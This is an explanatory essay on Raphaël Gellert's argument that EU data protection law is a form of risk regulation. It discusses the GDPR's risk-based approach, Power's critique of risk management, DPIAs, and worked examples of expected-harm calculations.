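# Raphaël Gellert on data protection as risk regulation and the precautionary alternative

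## The 2015 article and the law it addressed

Data protection law sets the rules for what organisations may do with information about people. Lawyers have usually explained it as a safeguard for privacy. In 2015 the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert proposed another explanation in *Data protection: a risk regulation?*, published in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* (volume 5, issue 1, pages 3–19). He asked whether data protection is a form of risk regulation, the kind of law that governments use against dangers such as pollution, and what that would mean for how the European Union was regulating data.

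Gellert first analysed data protection as a legal framework for regulating risks, and contrasted this reading with the classical one, in which the law protects informational privacy (roughly, a person's control over who knows what about them). Gellert then examined the "risk-based approach", which adjusts an organisation's duties to the risks of its data processing and leaves the organisation to assess most of those risks itself. Gellert hypothesised that this approach rests on a shift from the regulation of risk to regulation through risk. Gellert equated regulation through risk with "the risk management of everything", a phrase the accounting scholar Michael Power coined for the spread of organisational risk management into every area of governance. After discussing the approach's dangers and shortcomings, Gellert finally turned to the precautionary principle, under which authorities may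 act against a plausible serious harm before science has settled whether it is real. Gellert asked whether this principle could offer another way of regulating the risks of data processing, but gave only tentative answers.

The last step depends on the first, because precaution comes from risk regulation and would hardly apply to a law about something else. But the first step does not lead to precaution by itself. Someone who wants organisations to manage their own data risks can agree with Gellert that data protection is about risk, and then conclude that risk management is the obvious way to do it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the middle step, where Gellert has to show that a law can be about risk without using risk management as its method.

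Gellert was working on a doctorate on the same subject at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and completed it in 2017, according to LSTS's *Raphael Gellert*, a profile by the university's research group on law, science, technology and society. Oxford University Press published Gellert's book *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* in 2020. Gellert is now an assistant professor in ICT and private law at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Gellert's research has moved on to the digital economy, including manipulative website design, according to Radboud University's *Dr R.M. Gellert (Raphaël)*.

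### The rules of 1995

When Gellert wrote the article, the main European law on the subject was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive requires EU member states to reach a common result through their own legislation, so each country had its own data protection act based on the same principles.

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a medical record, or a customer number that someone can trace back to the customer. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with such data, including collecting, storing and deleting them. Most of the duties fall on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

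A supermarket with a loyalty card, for example, is a controller, and its record of each customer's purchases is personal data. Purpose limitation required it to collect the data for a specified purpose and not to use them later in a way incompatible with that purpose. If it gathered purchase records in order to give discounts, it could not simply hand them to a life insurer that wanted to set premiums. Data minimisation meant that it could hold no more data than the purpose needed, and it did not need to know a customer's religion to give discounts. The supermarket also needed a legal basis from a closed list: the customer's consent, a contract with the customer, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest of its own that the customer's interests and rights did not override. *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), a later article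 by Gellert, counted purpose limitation and data minimisation among the traditional principles of EU data protection.

These principles applied to the supermarket however harmless its discount scheme might be. Particular provisions of the Directive did refer to risk. Controllers had to take security measures appropriate to the risks of their processing, and national authorities had to examine in advance any processing likely to present specific risks to people's rights and freedoms. But in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data* (2016), István Böröcz, a researcher in Brussels, saw no central role for risk to privacy in the Directive.

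The Directive's stated aim was to protect fundamental rights, above all the right to privacy. Böröcz explains that it did not name a separate right to the protection of personal data because its drafters finished before the EU had its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 8 of the Charter contains such a right, and the Lisbon Treaty made the Charter binding in 2009. The law may limit the right where the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. Still, by 2015 data protection was a fundamental right in the EU, unlike pollution limits and food standards, and anyone who classes it with them has to explain what happens to that right.

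### The reform

In January 2012, the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation to carry it out. The European Parliament voted for its own version in March 2014, and the member states' governments agreed on theirs in June 2015. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it replaced the Directive in May 2018 (Digital Regulation Platform).

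Gellert's article came out during these negotiations. The next issue of the same journal carried an editorial by Christopher Kuner and colleagues, *Risk management in data protection*, which appeared on 12 May 2015, eleven months before the GDPR was adopted. Gellert was therefore responding to drafts and a policy debate, and criticisms that were fair in early 2015 may not be fair to the text that passed.

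Risk tools were already familiar in the field by then. Kuner and colleagues pointed to the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which requires government agencies to weigh costs against benefits before they match data from different databases. They also mentioned security breach laws, which often make an organisation's duty to notify depend on the risk to the people concerned.

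Gellert's 2020 book, whose chapters include *The risk-based approach in practice*, considered why the reformers wanted more of this. There Gellert described the Directive as "command and control" regulation, in which public authorities set standards, monitor what organisations do and correct their behaviour through sanctions or the threat of them. In Gellert's account, the threat of sanctions did not always deter, controllers were often unsure how to apply particular provisions, and some procedures, such as the duty to notify the authorities of processing, were inefficient. Changes in technology made these problems worse.

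The technologies discussed most were profiling, which uses data to predict or evaluate things about a person, and "big data", the analysis of very large data sets for patterns not specified beforehand. Purpose limitation is hard to apply to big data. For example, a supermarket that searches ten years of receipts for any correlations could not easily have told its customers in advance what the search was for.

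Descriptions of the risk-based approach differ over how far it goes. In 2016 Gellert described it as *replacing* the traditional principles with risk analysis tools, so that the controller assesses the benefits and harms of each processing operation to decide whether to go ahead. *What could possibly go wrong?*, an article on risks to rights under EU data protection law, describes a milder approach in which controllers *adapt* their obligations to the level of risk. Under the milder approach, the supermarket still needs a stated purpose and a legal basis, and it takes more care over them when its customers have more to lose. If risk analysis replaces the principles, the supermarket could send its receipts to the insurer whenever its own analysis showed more benefit than harm.

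The GDPR as adopted is much closer to the milder description. It keeps the principles of the 1995 Directive, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, says it is best understood as extending and refining the Directive's requirements. But the GDPR refers to risk much more often. Böröcz counted 75 occurrences of the word "risk" in it and complained that the text never explains what a risk to a right is or how to assess one. Quelle (2018) argues in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* that organisations now have to calibrate the law's norms in light of the risks they create for individuals. The reform therefore mainly changed how controllers work out what the principles require of them.

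### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

The vocabulary of this debate comes from fields such as engineering, insurance and environmental policy, and an icy doorstep is enough to explain it. The ice is a hazard, a source of possible harm. A risk is a possible harm described by how likely and how severe it is, for instance the chance that a courier slips on the step and breaks a wrist. One common definition, which Böröcz cites, puts this as a product:

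risk = probability of an event × a measure of its consequence

Suppose one delivery in 200 ends in a broken wrist that keeps the courier off work for 40 days, and one in ten ends in a twisted ankle that keeps the courier off work for two days. The expected loss from each injury is 0.2 days per delivery (40/200 and 2/10). The two risks are equal on this measure, although most couriers would probably not feel the same about them.

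Estimating these figures is risk assessment. Risk management is deciding how to respond to them, whether by salting the step, closing the path, putting up a warning sign or accepting the danger. Regulators have traditionally treated assessment as a matter of facts and management as a matter of values, but the two are hard to separate. Choosing to measure harm in lost working days, for example, is already a value judgement, because it counts no harm to a retired neighbour who breaks a hip on the same step.

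Under uncertainty, people can name the possible harms but cannot reliably estimate their probabilities. The householder knows that someone could fall, but has just moved in and doesn't know how often the step freezes or how many people use it. The legal scholars Maria Verónica Vargas and Giovanni De Gregorio distinguish this from ignorance, where nobody can even list the possible outcomes (Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*). They note that calculation lets regulators compare very different hazards on one scale. In their view, it also leaves out effects that are hard to measure, and it becomes inadequate when the probabilities are missing. Experts' judgements then mix with political and social ones, and facts become harder to separate from values.

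Organisations that process personal data are often more like the new householder than the courier company with its accident statistics. The supermarket can imagine that someone might infer an illness or a pregnancy from a customer's purchases, but it would struggle to say how often this will happen over the next ten years or how to quantify the harm. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that privacy violations and algorithmic bias are diffuse, depend on context and are hard to predict, whereas laboratories can test a food or a chemical. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since scientists can argue for a long time over a single chemical, but it identifies the main difficulty in applying risk assessment to personal data.

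### Regulation of risk and regulation through risk

Regulation of risk is law that targets a danger in the world, such as a legal limit on how much nitrogen dioxide a factory may emit. Legislators decide that the gas is dangerous, set a tolerable level with scientific advice, and write it into law. They may well have used risk assessment to choose that level, but once it is law, the factory's owner does not have to assess anything. Compliance depends on whether emissions exceed the limit, regardless of the owner's opinion of the danger.

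Regulation through risk uses risk assessment and risk management as its method. For example, a labour inspectorate that has the staff to visit only 500 of its 10,000 firms a year might score each firm on its size, sector and past violations, and inspect those with the highest scores. It uses risk to decide which firms to inspect, even if the rules it enforces concern payslips or holiday pay, which few people would call dangers.

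An agency can regulate a risk and regulate through risk at the same time, as when an environmental agency ranks factories by how likely they are to exceed the nitrogen dioxide limit. Vargas and De Gregorio, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, likewise treat these as roles that risk can play: it can be the focus of regulation or the reason for having rules, and it can also shape how regulators organise their work. The distinction is therefore useful for examining the role of risk in a given rule, but it would be a mistake to use it to sort whole statutes into one type or the other.

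Risk-based regulation also varies in who assesses the risk. Legislators set the nitrogen dioxide limit in public, and the labour inspectorate calculates its own scores. A firm with a low score may never see an inspector, but it owes its workers the same holiday pay as a firm with a high one. The risk-based approach to data protection goes further, because the regulated organisation estimates the risk itself and the estimate affects how much it has to do. A supermarket, for example, judges how likely its loyalty scheme is to harm customers and sets its precautions accordingly. Quelle thinks the approach could improve the protection of rights if controllers and authorities handle it well, but sees a risk specific to it in relying on controllers to work out what good compliance means.

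## Data protection as the regulation of risks

The classical explanation of data protection starts from the person the data describe. In the 1960s the American lawyer Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. Albers's *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law* (2026) recounts how a group of German scholars built on this definition in a 1972 proposal for data protection. In its 1983 ruling on the national census, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave lasting influence to a related idea, a right to "informational self-determination".

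The idea that the law exists to give people control over their information explains why a supermarket may need a customer's consent to use her purchase records, and why she may ask to see them. But it explains less well why four of the six legal bases for processing do not depend on her agreement, or why the supermarket must keep the records secure even if she does not care about them.

The law's scope is even harder to explain this way. Privacy law traditionally protects a private sphere, and its protection weakens once information becomes public, as Yang and Yan explain in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* (2026). The GDPR covers all personal data, including data people have published themselves. Some national courts in Europe nevertheless declined to apply data protection rules where the processing did not infringe privacy, and Chinese courts have dismissed claims because the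 data were not private. Yang and Yan add that the stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, have at least as much to do with discrimination as with privacy.

These features are easier to explain if data protection regulates risks, as Gellert proposed. On this view, the law permits a useful but dangerous activity under conditions that apply before anyone is harmed. The early history fits this fairly well. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. European governments were then setting up or planning computerised population registers. The laws rarely mentioned anything like privacy, and they set conditions for the new systems without forbidding them. Siegbert Alber, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, later remarked that nobody would need data protection if the law generally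 prohibited processing.

Risk also helps explain why the law protects people who are merely *identifiable*. A vehicle identification number reveals nothing about a driver until someone matches it with a register. Albers, who explains data protection through fundamental rights, points out that the law is meant to prevent such unwanted connections, so it has to apply before the risks materialise.

But risk explains some parts of data protection badly. A customer can demand a copy of her receipts without showing that they endanger her. A pharmacist who reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity wrongs the neighbour even if nothing comes of it. A defender of the risk explanation can reply that access helps people discover misuse, and that the pharmacist's reading is itself the harm. But the second reply makes "harm" mean much the same as "violation of a right", so risk no longer explains what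 the right is for.

### Beck's risk society

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave the best-known account of why modern politics is so occupied with risk. In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, he argued that industrial societies produce dangers through their own technical progress. These societies had long fought mainly over how to distribute wealth, but now they also had to fight over how to distribute the dangers created in producing it. Politics therefore turned to managing those dangers.

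Van den Berg (2026), in *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem*, describes how Europeans until the Middle Ages attributed disasters to God, fate or bad luck, and how probability theory later allowed people to treat the future as something they could influence. Insurance and safer houses followed. Beck argued that nuclear and chemical hazards came out of this same science, but its methods could not control them. Nobody can see or smell radiation, so the public depends on experts to learn that it is in danger. The damage crosses borders and may appear decades later. When a hundred factories pollute a river, each within its permit, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible.

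Much of this applies to data processing. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, cite a warning from 1981 that computers were greatly increasing the speed and volume of information handling and the number of people affected, while making distance almost irrelevant. A customer cannot perceive the profile that a data broker has compiled about her, possibly from dozens of sources that each disclosed something trivial.

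One difference between these risks and Beck's causes difficulty for Gellert. Beck's hazards are mostly unintended side effects, such as radiation leaking from a reactor. But when an insurer buys purchase records to raise some customers' premiums, the higher premiums are the purpose. This looks less like an accident than like a wrong that one party does to another, which is what rights usually address. The risk explanation is therefore more convincing for data breaches, errors and unforeseen inferences than for deliberate exploitation.

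Harm from data also usually depends on somebody's decision, whereas radiation damages cells whatever anyone decides. The law can therefore restrict what an insurer does with a profile as well as who compiles it. However, no instrument detects profiling the way a Geiger counter detects radiation. Beck wrote of a "digital freedom risk" in 2013, after Edward Snowden had disclosed the extent of American electronic surveillance, and observed that people may not notice losing this kind of freedom because they feel no pain.

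### Standards, information and behaviour

In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin divided risk regulation regimes, the systems governments use to deal with such dangers, into three parts: setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. A thermostat likewise has a target temperature, a thermometer and a switch that turns on the boiler, and the room gets too hot or too cold if any of them fails.

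The following comparison between a factory's emissions and the GDPR is an illustration of the model, and does not come from Gellert:

| Part of the regime | Nitrogen dioxide from a factory | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | A legal limit on emissions | The data protection principles, the list of legal bases, stricter rules for sensitive data |
| Gathering information | Sensors, inspections, emission reports | Records of processing, impact assessments, notification of breaches within 72 hours, investigations by national authorities |
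| Changing behaviour | Fines and closure orders | Fines, bans on processing, compensation through the courts, a duty to design safeguards into systems |

The two columns differ most in their standards. A sensor can show whether a factory exceeds its limit, but two competent lawyers may disagree over whether a supermarket holds more data than it needs for its purpose. Yeung and Bygrave describe the GDPR's principles as a hybrid that restricts how organisations handle data and requires certain results, such as accuracy and security. They suggest that this may reflect legislators' uncertainty about the interests at stake and their wish to keep up with technology. Broad principles can work in a close-knit sector like nuclear power, where firms understand the key terms in the same way, but the GDPR applies to organisations as different as corner shops and Facebook, which may not share such an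 understanding.

Gathering information is difficult too, because many national authorities are short of staff. They depend heavily on what controllers tell them, as the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows. Before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must describe its plans, judge whether they are necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list its countermeasures. If the risk would remain high, the controller must consult the authority, which can ban the processing. In most cases, then, the controller interprets the standard, collects the information and decides what to change.

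The ease of the mapping is only limited evidence that data protection is risk regulation. Tax law also has standards (the rates), information (the returns) and ways of changing behaviour (the penalties), and few people would call it risk regulation. Yeung and Bygrave themselves say that any control system has these three functions. The model shows that data protection is regulation, but Gellert also needs to show that what it regulates is a danger.

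Yeung and Bygrave, referring to Gellert's 2015 article, write that data protection guards a democratic "commons", a moral and cultural environment, much as environmental law guards the natural one. Suppose every customer of an online bookshop is content to let it profile her purchases. If readers in general then become wary of buying political books, public debate suffers, although each of them agreed to the profiling. Individual control over information does not account for this loss. But the probability of such a loss would also be very hard to estimate, so the analogy supports regulating a danger more than it supports calculating one.

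### Have lawyers always managed risks?

In his 2016 article *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law*, Gellert found that the risk-based and rights-based approaches are much more alike than many participants in the reform debate had claimed. They had presented the two as opposites. Under the rights-based approach, data protection duties and rights apply to all processing, whatever its level of risk. Gellert found that both approaches aim to manage the risks of processing and that both use two balancing tests, with safeguards (measures to reduce the risk) added at the second.

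The supermarket, which is not Gellert's example, wants to analyse receipts to plan its stock. A lawyer might ask whether this aim is important enough to justify using customers' data at all, and then whether the analysis intrudes too far. The lawyer might object to the first design but accept it once the supermarket removes the names and deletes the receipts after a year. A risk manager would ask whether the project is worth any risk, and then compare its benefits with the risk that remains after the same precautions. The lawyer and the risk manager use different terms, but they could easily recommend the same measures.

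For Gellert, the difference is that the risk-based approach tailors the management of risks to each case, while the rights-based approach manages them from the outset, once and for all. For instance, the legislature has decided that every controller needs a specified purpose, and the supermarket cannot change that decision. Tailoring can take account of dangers that the legislature did not foresee, but a fixed rule gives customers something to rely on even if the supermarket assesses its own plans generously.

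This contrast is a little too simple, because even the 1995 Directive required case-by-case balancing when a controller relied on its legitimate interests. The 2016 argument also weakens the 2015 hypothesis of a shift from the regulation of risk to regulation through risk. If lawyers were already managing risks in much the same way, the reform changed the method less than it changed who does the balancing and when.

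Gellert and the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot also exchanged views on balancing in the *European Data Protection Law Review*. Gellert's *On Risk, Balancing, and Data Protection* (2017) responded to van der Sloot, whose *Ten Questions about Balancing* (2017) followed in the same issue. Van der Sloot had already objected to balancing in *The Practical and Theoretical Problems with 'balancing'* (2016). He argued that it moves fundamental rights away from a deontological understanding, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, towards a utilitarian one, which judges acts by their overall consequences, and that this could in time make human rights frameworks redundant.

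One of van der Sloot's two main cases concerned the perfume company Coty, which asked a German savings bank to name the holder of an account that someone had used to sell counterfeit perfume. The bank refused, citing banking secrecy. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that national law could not give banks an unlimited right to refuse, because such a rule settled the matter in advance and left no room to balance the customer's data protection against Coty's rights.

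If Gellert is right that the rights-based approach itself consists of balancing, van der Sloot's objection also applies to ordinary data protection law, and abandoning the risk-based approach would not answer it. Katherine Nolan, a law lecturer in Dublin, notes that the GDPR's wording that the right to data protection is not absolute and must be balanced against other fundamental rights comes from earlier court judgments. This supports Gellert's view, because it shows that judges were balancing the right well before controllers had to write risk assessments.

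### Rights and probabilities

The word "risk" itself remains a worry. Yeung and Bygrave borrow an example about a water purification technology that is toxic to fish. If a lake has 100 fish and the projected loss is 20%, we expect to lose 20 fish and can compare this loss with the value of clean water. Fundamental rights are supposed to prevent this kind of comparison. They mark moral boundaries, and crossing one without justification is a serious wrong, however large the benefit. Reading five years of someone's diaries is worse than reading one letter, but Yeung and Bygrave don't think this means we can simply rank violations from trivial to serious.

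They solve this by separating clear violations from doubtful ones. For example, a company cannot have its smart speakers record everything a household says in order to target advertisements, whatever its risk assessment shows. Risk matters in borderline cases, where it is uncertain whether the processing would violate a right. The more probable and severe the violation, the stricter the safeguards must be.

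This protects the boundary, but it leaves two difficulties. It reintroduces severity as a matter of degree, although violations were not supposed to fit easily on a scale. Uncertainty about whether a practice counts as a violation also differs from uncertainty about whether something will happen. For example, everyone agrees that it would be wrong for a hospital's records to end up on the internet, and the only uncertainty is whether someone will break in. Controllers face both kinds of uncertainty, and statistics about past break-ins don't help resolve a disputed point of law.

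Still, calling a rights violation a risk does not by itself turn the right into an interest to be weighed. Speed limits reduce the risk that drivers kill people, but they do not imply that a driver may kill a pedestrian if the journey is valuable enough. The right is in danger when controllers have to respect it only if the estimated risk is high enough. Europe's data protection authorities made a similar distinction in a 2014 joint statement, reproduced by the Swiss legal site datenrecht. They accepted that compliance measures could vary with risk, but not that the strength of individuals' rights could. They also complained that the risk-based approach was "increasingly and wrongly" regarded as an alternative to those rights.

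Yeung and Bygrave therefore support part of Gellert's project. They treat the GDPR as an organised attempt to change behaviour or manage risk, and argue that lawyers can learn from the study of regulation. They also think scholars of regulation have taken too narrow a view of rights and human rights scholars have given little thought to risk. Maximilian von Grafenstein (2021) goes further and argues that concepts from risk regulation can help clarify what the fundamental right to data protection protects.

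### Data protection as infrastructure regulation

Gellert's account is not the only alternative to the privacy explanation. Albers sees data protection as a bundle of rights and rules at several levels, to which all fundamental rights can contribute. Yang and Yan argue that data protection regulates infrastructure. They rely on Brett Frischmann's definition of infrastructure as a resource that many people can use at once, or nearly so, and that serves as an input to a wide range of other activities. They argue that data, like roads, meet this definition.

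They compare data protection to a transport system. The legal bases for processing are like motorways and cycle lanes, which allow different kinds of traffic on different terms. Purpose limitation and similar principles create "no traffic zones". DPIAs resemble driving licences and vehicle maintenance records, and the national authorities act as transport police.

The infrastructure view explains why the 1995 Directive and the GDPR also aim to let personal data move freely between member states. Accounts based on privacy or risk tend to leave this aim in the background, and it would be an odd one for a law concerned only with danger. The German census ruling also fits the infrastructure view. The court found parts of the census law unconstitutional and required safeguards, including independent supervision and the deletion of some data. Parliament passed a revised law in 1985, and the census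 took place in 1987.

However, a good deal of transport regulation is risk regulation, such as vehicle inspections and speed limits, which exist because traffic kills people. Yang and Yan themselves want safeguards against the diffuse risks of data-driven systems, so their view differs from Gellert's mainly in its priorities. A regulator of infrastructure has to ask which kinds of processing to restrict, as a regulator of dangers does, but also who benefits from the flow of data and who pays for the infrastructure's upkeep. The road comparison is limited, too, because a road contains no information about the people who live beside it and so has no equivalent to a person's right to obtain a copy of their data.

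## The case against managing everything as risk

Regulating dangers means deciding how large each one is and what to do about it. The risk-based approach to data protection gives much of this work to the organisations that process the data. Gellert's objection to this draws on *The Risk Management of Everything*, a short book Michael Power wrote for the think tank Demos in 2004.

Power described how risk management had spread since the mid-1990s from specialised fields into the running of companies, hospitals and government departments. He worried that people who must be able to account for every decision attend to the secondary danger of being blamed as well as to the original danger. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan the patient does not need. In Power's view, professional judgement gives way to procedures that are easy to defend afterwards, and organisations become less willing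 to admit what they do not know.

Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell developed a related theory of "risk colonisation" in 2006. They distinguished societal risks, which threaten the public or the environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the bodies that manage societal risks. Managing societal risks creates institutional ones. Once a food agency has promised to prevent food poisoning, for instance, every outbreak counts as its failure. The agency can defend itself by redefining its task as keeping outbreaks to an acceptable level. Failures are then easier to explain, but the agency now manages its own reputation as well as food safety, and the language of risk spreads to matters that have little to do with physical danger.

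Gellert hypothesized in *Data protection* that the risk-based approach belongs to this trend. For example, if thieves steal the customer database of the supermarket with the loyalty card, the customers suffer, and so does the supermarket, because newspapers will report the theft. But if the supermarket sells advertisers its guesses about which customers are pregnant, and nobody finds out, the customers may face considerable danger while the supermarket faces almost none. A company that mainly manages dangers to itself would guard the database well and keep selling the guesses. People can rarely see what happens to data about them, so this difference in danger is probably common.

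At least one of the dangers in Gellert's article seems to fit this pattern. Quelle cites the article for a problem, presumably that controllers look at the risks from their own side. Official guidelines on data protection impact assessments later addressed this problem by telling controllers to take "the perspective of the data subjects", the people whose data they process.

### The case for the risk-based approach

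Supporters of the risk-based approach had a serious argument, and much of it came from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton & Williams partly funded by member companies. Its paper *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy* (2014) followed a workshop in Paris with more than 50 privacy experts, industry representatives and regulators. Data protection principles are abstract, the engineers and data scientists who have to apply them are seldom lawyers, and regulators cannot examine everything. The Centre wanted both groups to concentrate on serious dangers and stop spending effort on paperwork that protects nobody.

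It proposed a scoring table. For each of eleven harms, from bodily injury to a loss of social trust, a business would rate the likelihood and the seriousness on scales up to ten. It would do this separately for unjustified collection of data, inappropriate use and security breaches, giving a maximum score of 300. The business would then reduce any significant risk and weigh what remained against the benefits. Benefits to the business alone would be unlikely to outweigh a significant risk to individuals unless the business adopted safeguards. This would restrict businesses, but only where a risk is significant, and each business would decide which risks are significant, subject to any guidance from its regulator.

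The same paper contains some evidence for Power's thesis. It observed that companies already routinely assessed privacy risks to themselves, such as lawsuits and damage to their reputation, but that "very few organisations or regulators" were motivated by the effect on individuals and society. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership hoped to change this, and asked how a company should combine the two assessments when they do not overlap. Power's thesis suggests that the company's own risks will usually take priority. Regulators can counteract this tendency by checking assessments and punishing bad ones, so that a danger to customers becomes a danger to the company too. The Centre expected much heavier penalties where an assessment was missing or plainly inadequate.

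A less noticed weakness is that the Centre wanted businesses to consider harm to the "reasonable man or woman" and not to people with particular sensitivities. It compared this to tort law, which it said ignores the "egg-shell skull". The eggshell-skull rule in English and American law is the opposite, since a wrongdoer must pay for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. An assessment based on the average customer would miss the far greater harm that a leaked address could do to a woman hiding from a violent former partner.

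In November, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership published *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), which insisted that risk management "does not alter rights or obligations". It listed many existing uses of risk tools. US law, for example, had required federal agencies to assess the privacy impact of their systems since 2003, and the UK's data protection authority had published the first European handbook for such assessments in 2007. The Centre conceded that there was no agreed list of the harms data processing can cause, although risk management in other fields starts from such a list.

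In a statement on 30 May 2014, three weeks before the Centre's first paper, the EU's data protection authorities said that compliance measures could vary with risk, but people's rights and the basic principles could not. Even a controller whose processing was harmless had to keep some record of it. Falque-Pierrotin (2014), who chaired the authorities' joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, sent the statement to the US State Department that June.

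The Centre for Information Policy Leadership and the authorities therefore agreed, at least in words, that risk management does not alter rights, but they disagreed about what goes into the assessment. In its November paper, the Centre described risk management as a balancing test that includes the controller's own rights and interests and the likely benefits of the processing. Under the statement that Falque-Pierrotin sent to Washington, the controller's interests are irrelevant to the size of the risk. They count only in a separate test, when the controller relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing. This separation prevents a company from using its profits to make a risk look smaller.

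However, it may be impossible to scale compliance measures to risk while leaving rights entirely unaffected. Quelle (2017), in *The ‘Risk Revolution’ in EU Data Protection Law*, argued that lawmakers cannot both require controllers to calibrate their compliance measures to risk and maintain that their legal obligations are unaffected. If a low-risk controller may set up a slower and cheaper system for answering requests for data, its customers' right of access is weaker in practice, even if the statute describes it in the same words. In the version republished in 2018, Quelle mentions a person who used her right of access to get her travel data from a train operator, only so that her employer would reimburse her commute. Her case involves hardly any risk, but she still has the right and it is useful to her.

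Quelle's argument also reduces the difference between a risk-based approach that replaces the principles and one that only adapts them. A controller that decides how much a principle demands in its own case can improve on the legislature's rules but also second-guess them.

### An insurer's calculation

A decision based on expected harm can depend heavily on the figures used, as an invented example shows. A health insurer wants to track the fitness of 100,000 customers through their watches and expects a benefit of €2 million from lower claims. Its analysts estimate that each customer has a 1% chance of losing €200, perhaps because the watch misreads a heart condition and the insurer wrongly raises the premium. The expected harm is 100,000 × 0.01 × €200, or €200,000, which is a tenth of the benefit, so the insurer goes ahead.

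But the analysts have no record of similar schemes, and the true chance could lie anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

| True chance of loss | Customers who lose €200 | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | €20,000 | €1,980,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | €200,000 | €1,800,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | €2 million | €0 |
| 20% | 20,000 | €4 million | −€2 million |

The decision flips at 10%, well inside the range. It would also flip if the chance were 1% but the average loss were more than €2,000, for instance because some customers lost their cover altogether. The insurer's staff can reach the convenient answer without lying, by choosing one plausible figure out of many, and they work for the company that receives the €2 million.

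Better figures would not settle who bears the loss. At 1%, the harm averages €2 per customer, but it all falls on a thousand customers who lose €200 each, while the insurer keeps the gain. Even if the insurer gave every customer €10 from its savings, those thousand would still be €190 worse off. Subtracting total harm from total benefit ignores this, and a wrongly charged customer may reasonably say she never agreed to pay for other people's discounts.

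Pearce (2017) made a similar point about probabilities in *Big Data and the Reform of the European Data Protection Framework*, when examining proposals to apply data protection law only to data that create a significant risk of identifying or harming someone. These proposals would go further than the GDPR's risk-based approach, because low-risk data would fall outside the law altogether, but his doubts about the probability estimates apply to both.

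The UK's data protection authority, for example, advised organisations in 2012 to ask whether a "motivated intruder" could identify people in anonymised data. It admitted in the same document that the risk is "essentially unpredictable", because nobody knows what other data are or will become available. Netflix had already run into this problem after releasing anonymised film ratings from 500,000 subscribers for a competition. In 2008 two researchers showed that they could identify some of the subscribers by comparing the ratings with reviews on a public film website, a danger that an estimate based only on the released file would have missed. They also inferred the subscribers' apparent political preferences.

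Pearce also asked who should decide how much risk is acceptable. A utilitarian may accept the insurer's scheme if the calculations are right, while someone who thinks constant monitoring violates human dignity will reject it regardless. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether risk regulation has worked, since a harm that never happened may never have been likely. Pearce did not oppose risk management, which exists to deal with uncertainty, but he objected that lawyers were borrowing its tools without reading the research on their limits. He also worried about too much caution, because controllers who cannot estimate a risk may abandon useful projects for fear of a penalty.

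### A risk to a right

The GDPR's main tool for such estimates is the DPIA under Article 35. In *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), Gellert called it the first risk management tool to be enshrined in EU data protection law. Large-scale processing of sensitive data always requires a DPIA, so the insurer would have to carry one out before it collected any heartbeat data. National authorities publish lists of other processing that needs one. Controllers can be fined for skipping it. As *What could possibly go wrong?* recounts, the Dutch authority fined the national police in 2022 for sending camera cars through Rotterdam to look for breaches of social distancing rules without a prior DPIA.

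Assessing risks to people's "rights and freedoms" combines two ideas, rights and risk, that work differently. A court deciding whether someone has violated a right hears both sides, applies the law to events that have usually already happened, and gives reasons that others can challenge. A risk assessor predicts what may happen and how bad it would be, often without hearing from the people concerned.

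In *A risk to a right?* (2016), Niels van Dijk, Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit warned that merging the two ideas could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict, and that DPIAs in their current form might themselves endanger the rights to privacy and data protection. According to Quelle, they suggested that controllers act as a kind of court "for upstream adjudication", deciding questions about rights before any case reaches a judge, which would leave the insurer judging its own conduct.

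In their earlier conference paper, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) asked what kinds of knowledge an assessment should use, who may take part and who gets to answer those questions. They thought environmental governance might have lessons, since it has dealt with new technologies for much longer. The DPIA compares poorly with an EU environmental impact assessment, in which a motorway developer must describe the reasonable alternatives it studied and explain its choice, and the public has a right to comment. In a DPIA, the controller must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", and without harming its commercial interests. The insurer could therefore complete its DPIA without asking any customers whether €200 was the right figure.

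DPIAs are still useful, because without them the insurer might not have considered the losses at all. A written assessment also gives the authority something to dispute. The criticism is mainly about who takes part, and legislators could address much of it by requiring consultation and publication.

### Compliance risk

In 2017 Gellert gave a more favourable account of what the GDPR means by risk. Under Article 35, the controller must look for risks to people's rights and freedoms, but it formally assesses the impact on the protection of personal data, and the text does not explain how the two are related. Gellert argued that the GDPR is concerned with compliance risk, the likelihood and severity of a failure to comply with data protection law. He treated violations of people's other rights as consequences of such a failure, which the controller must consider when deciding whether to proceed.

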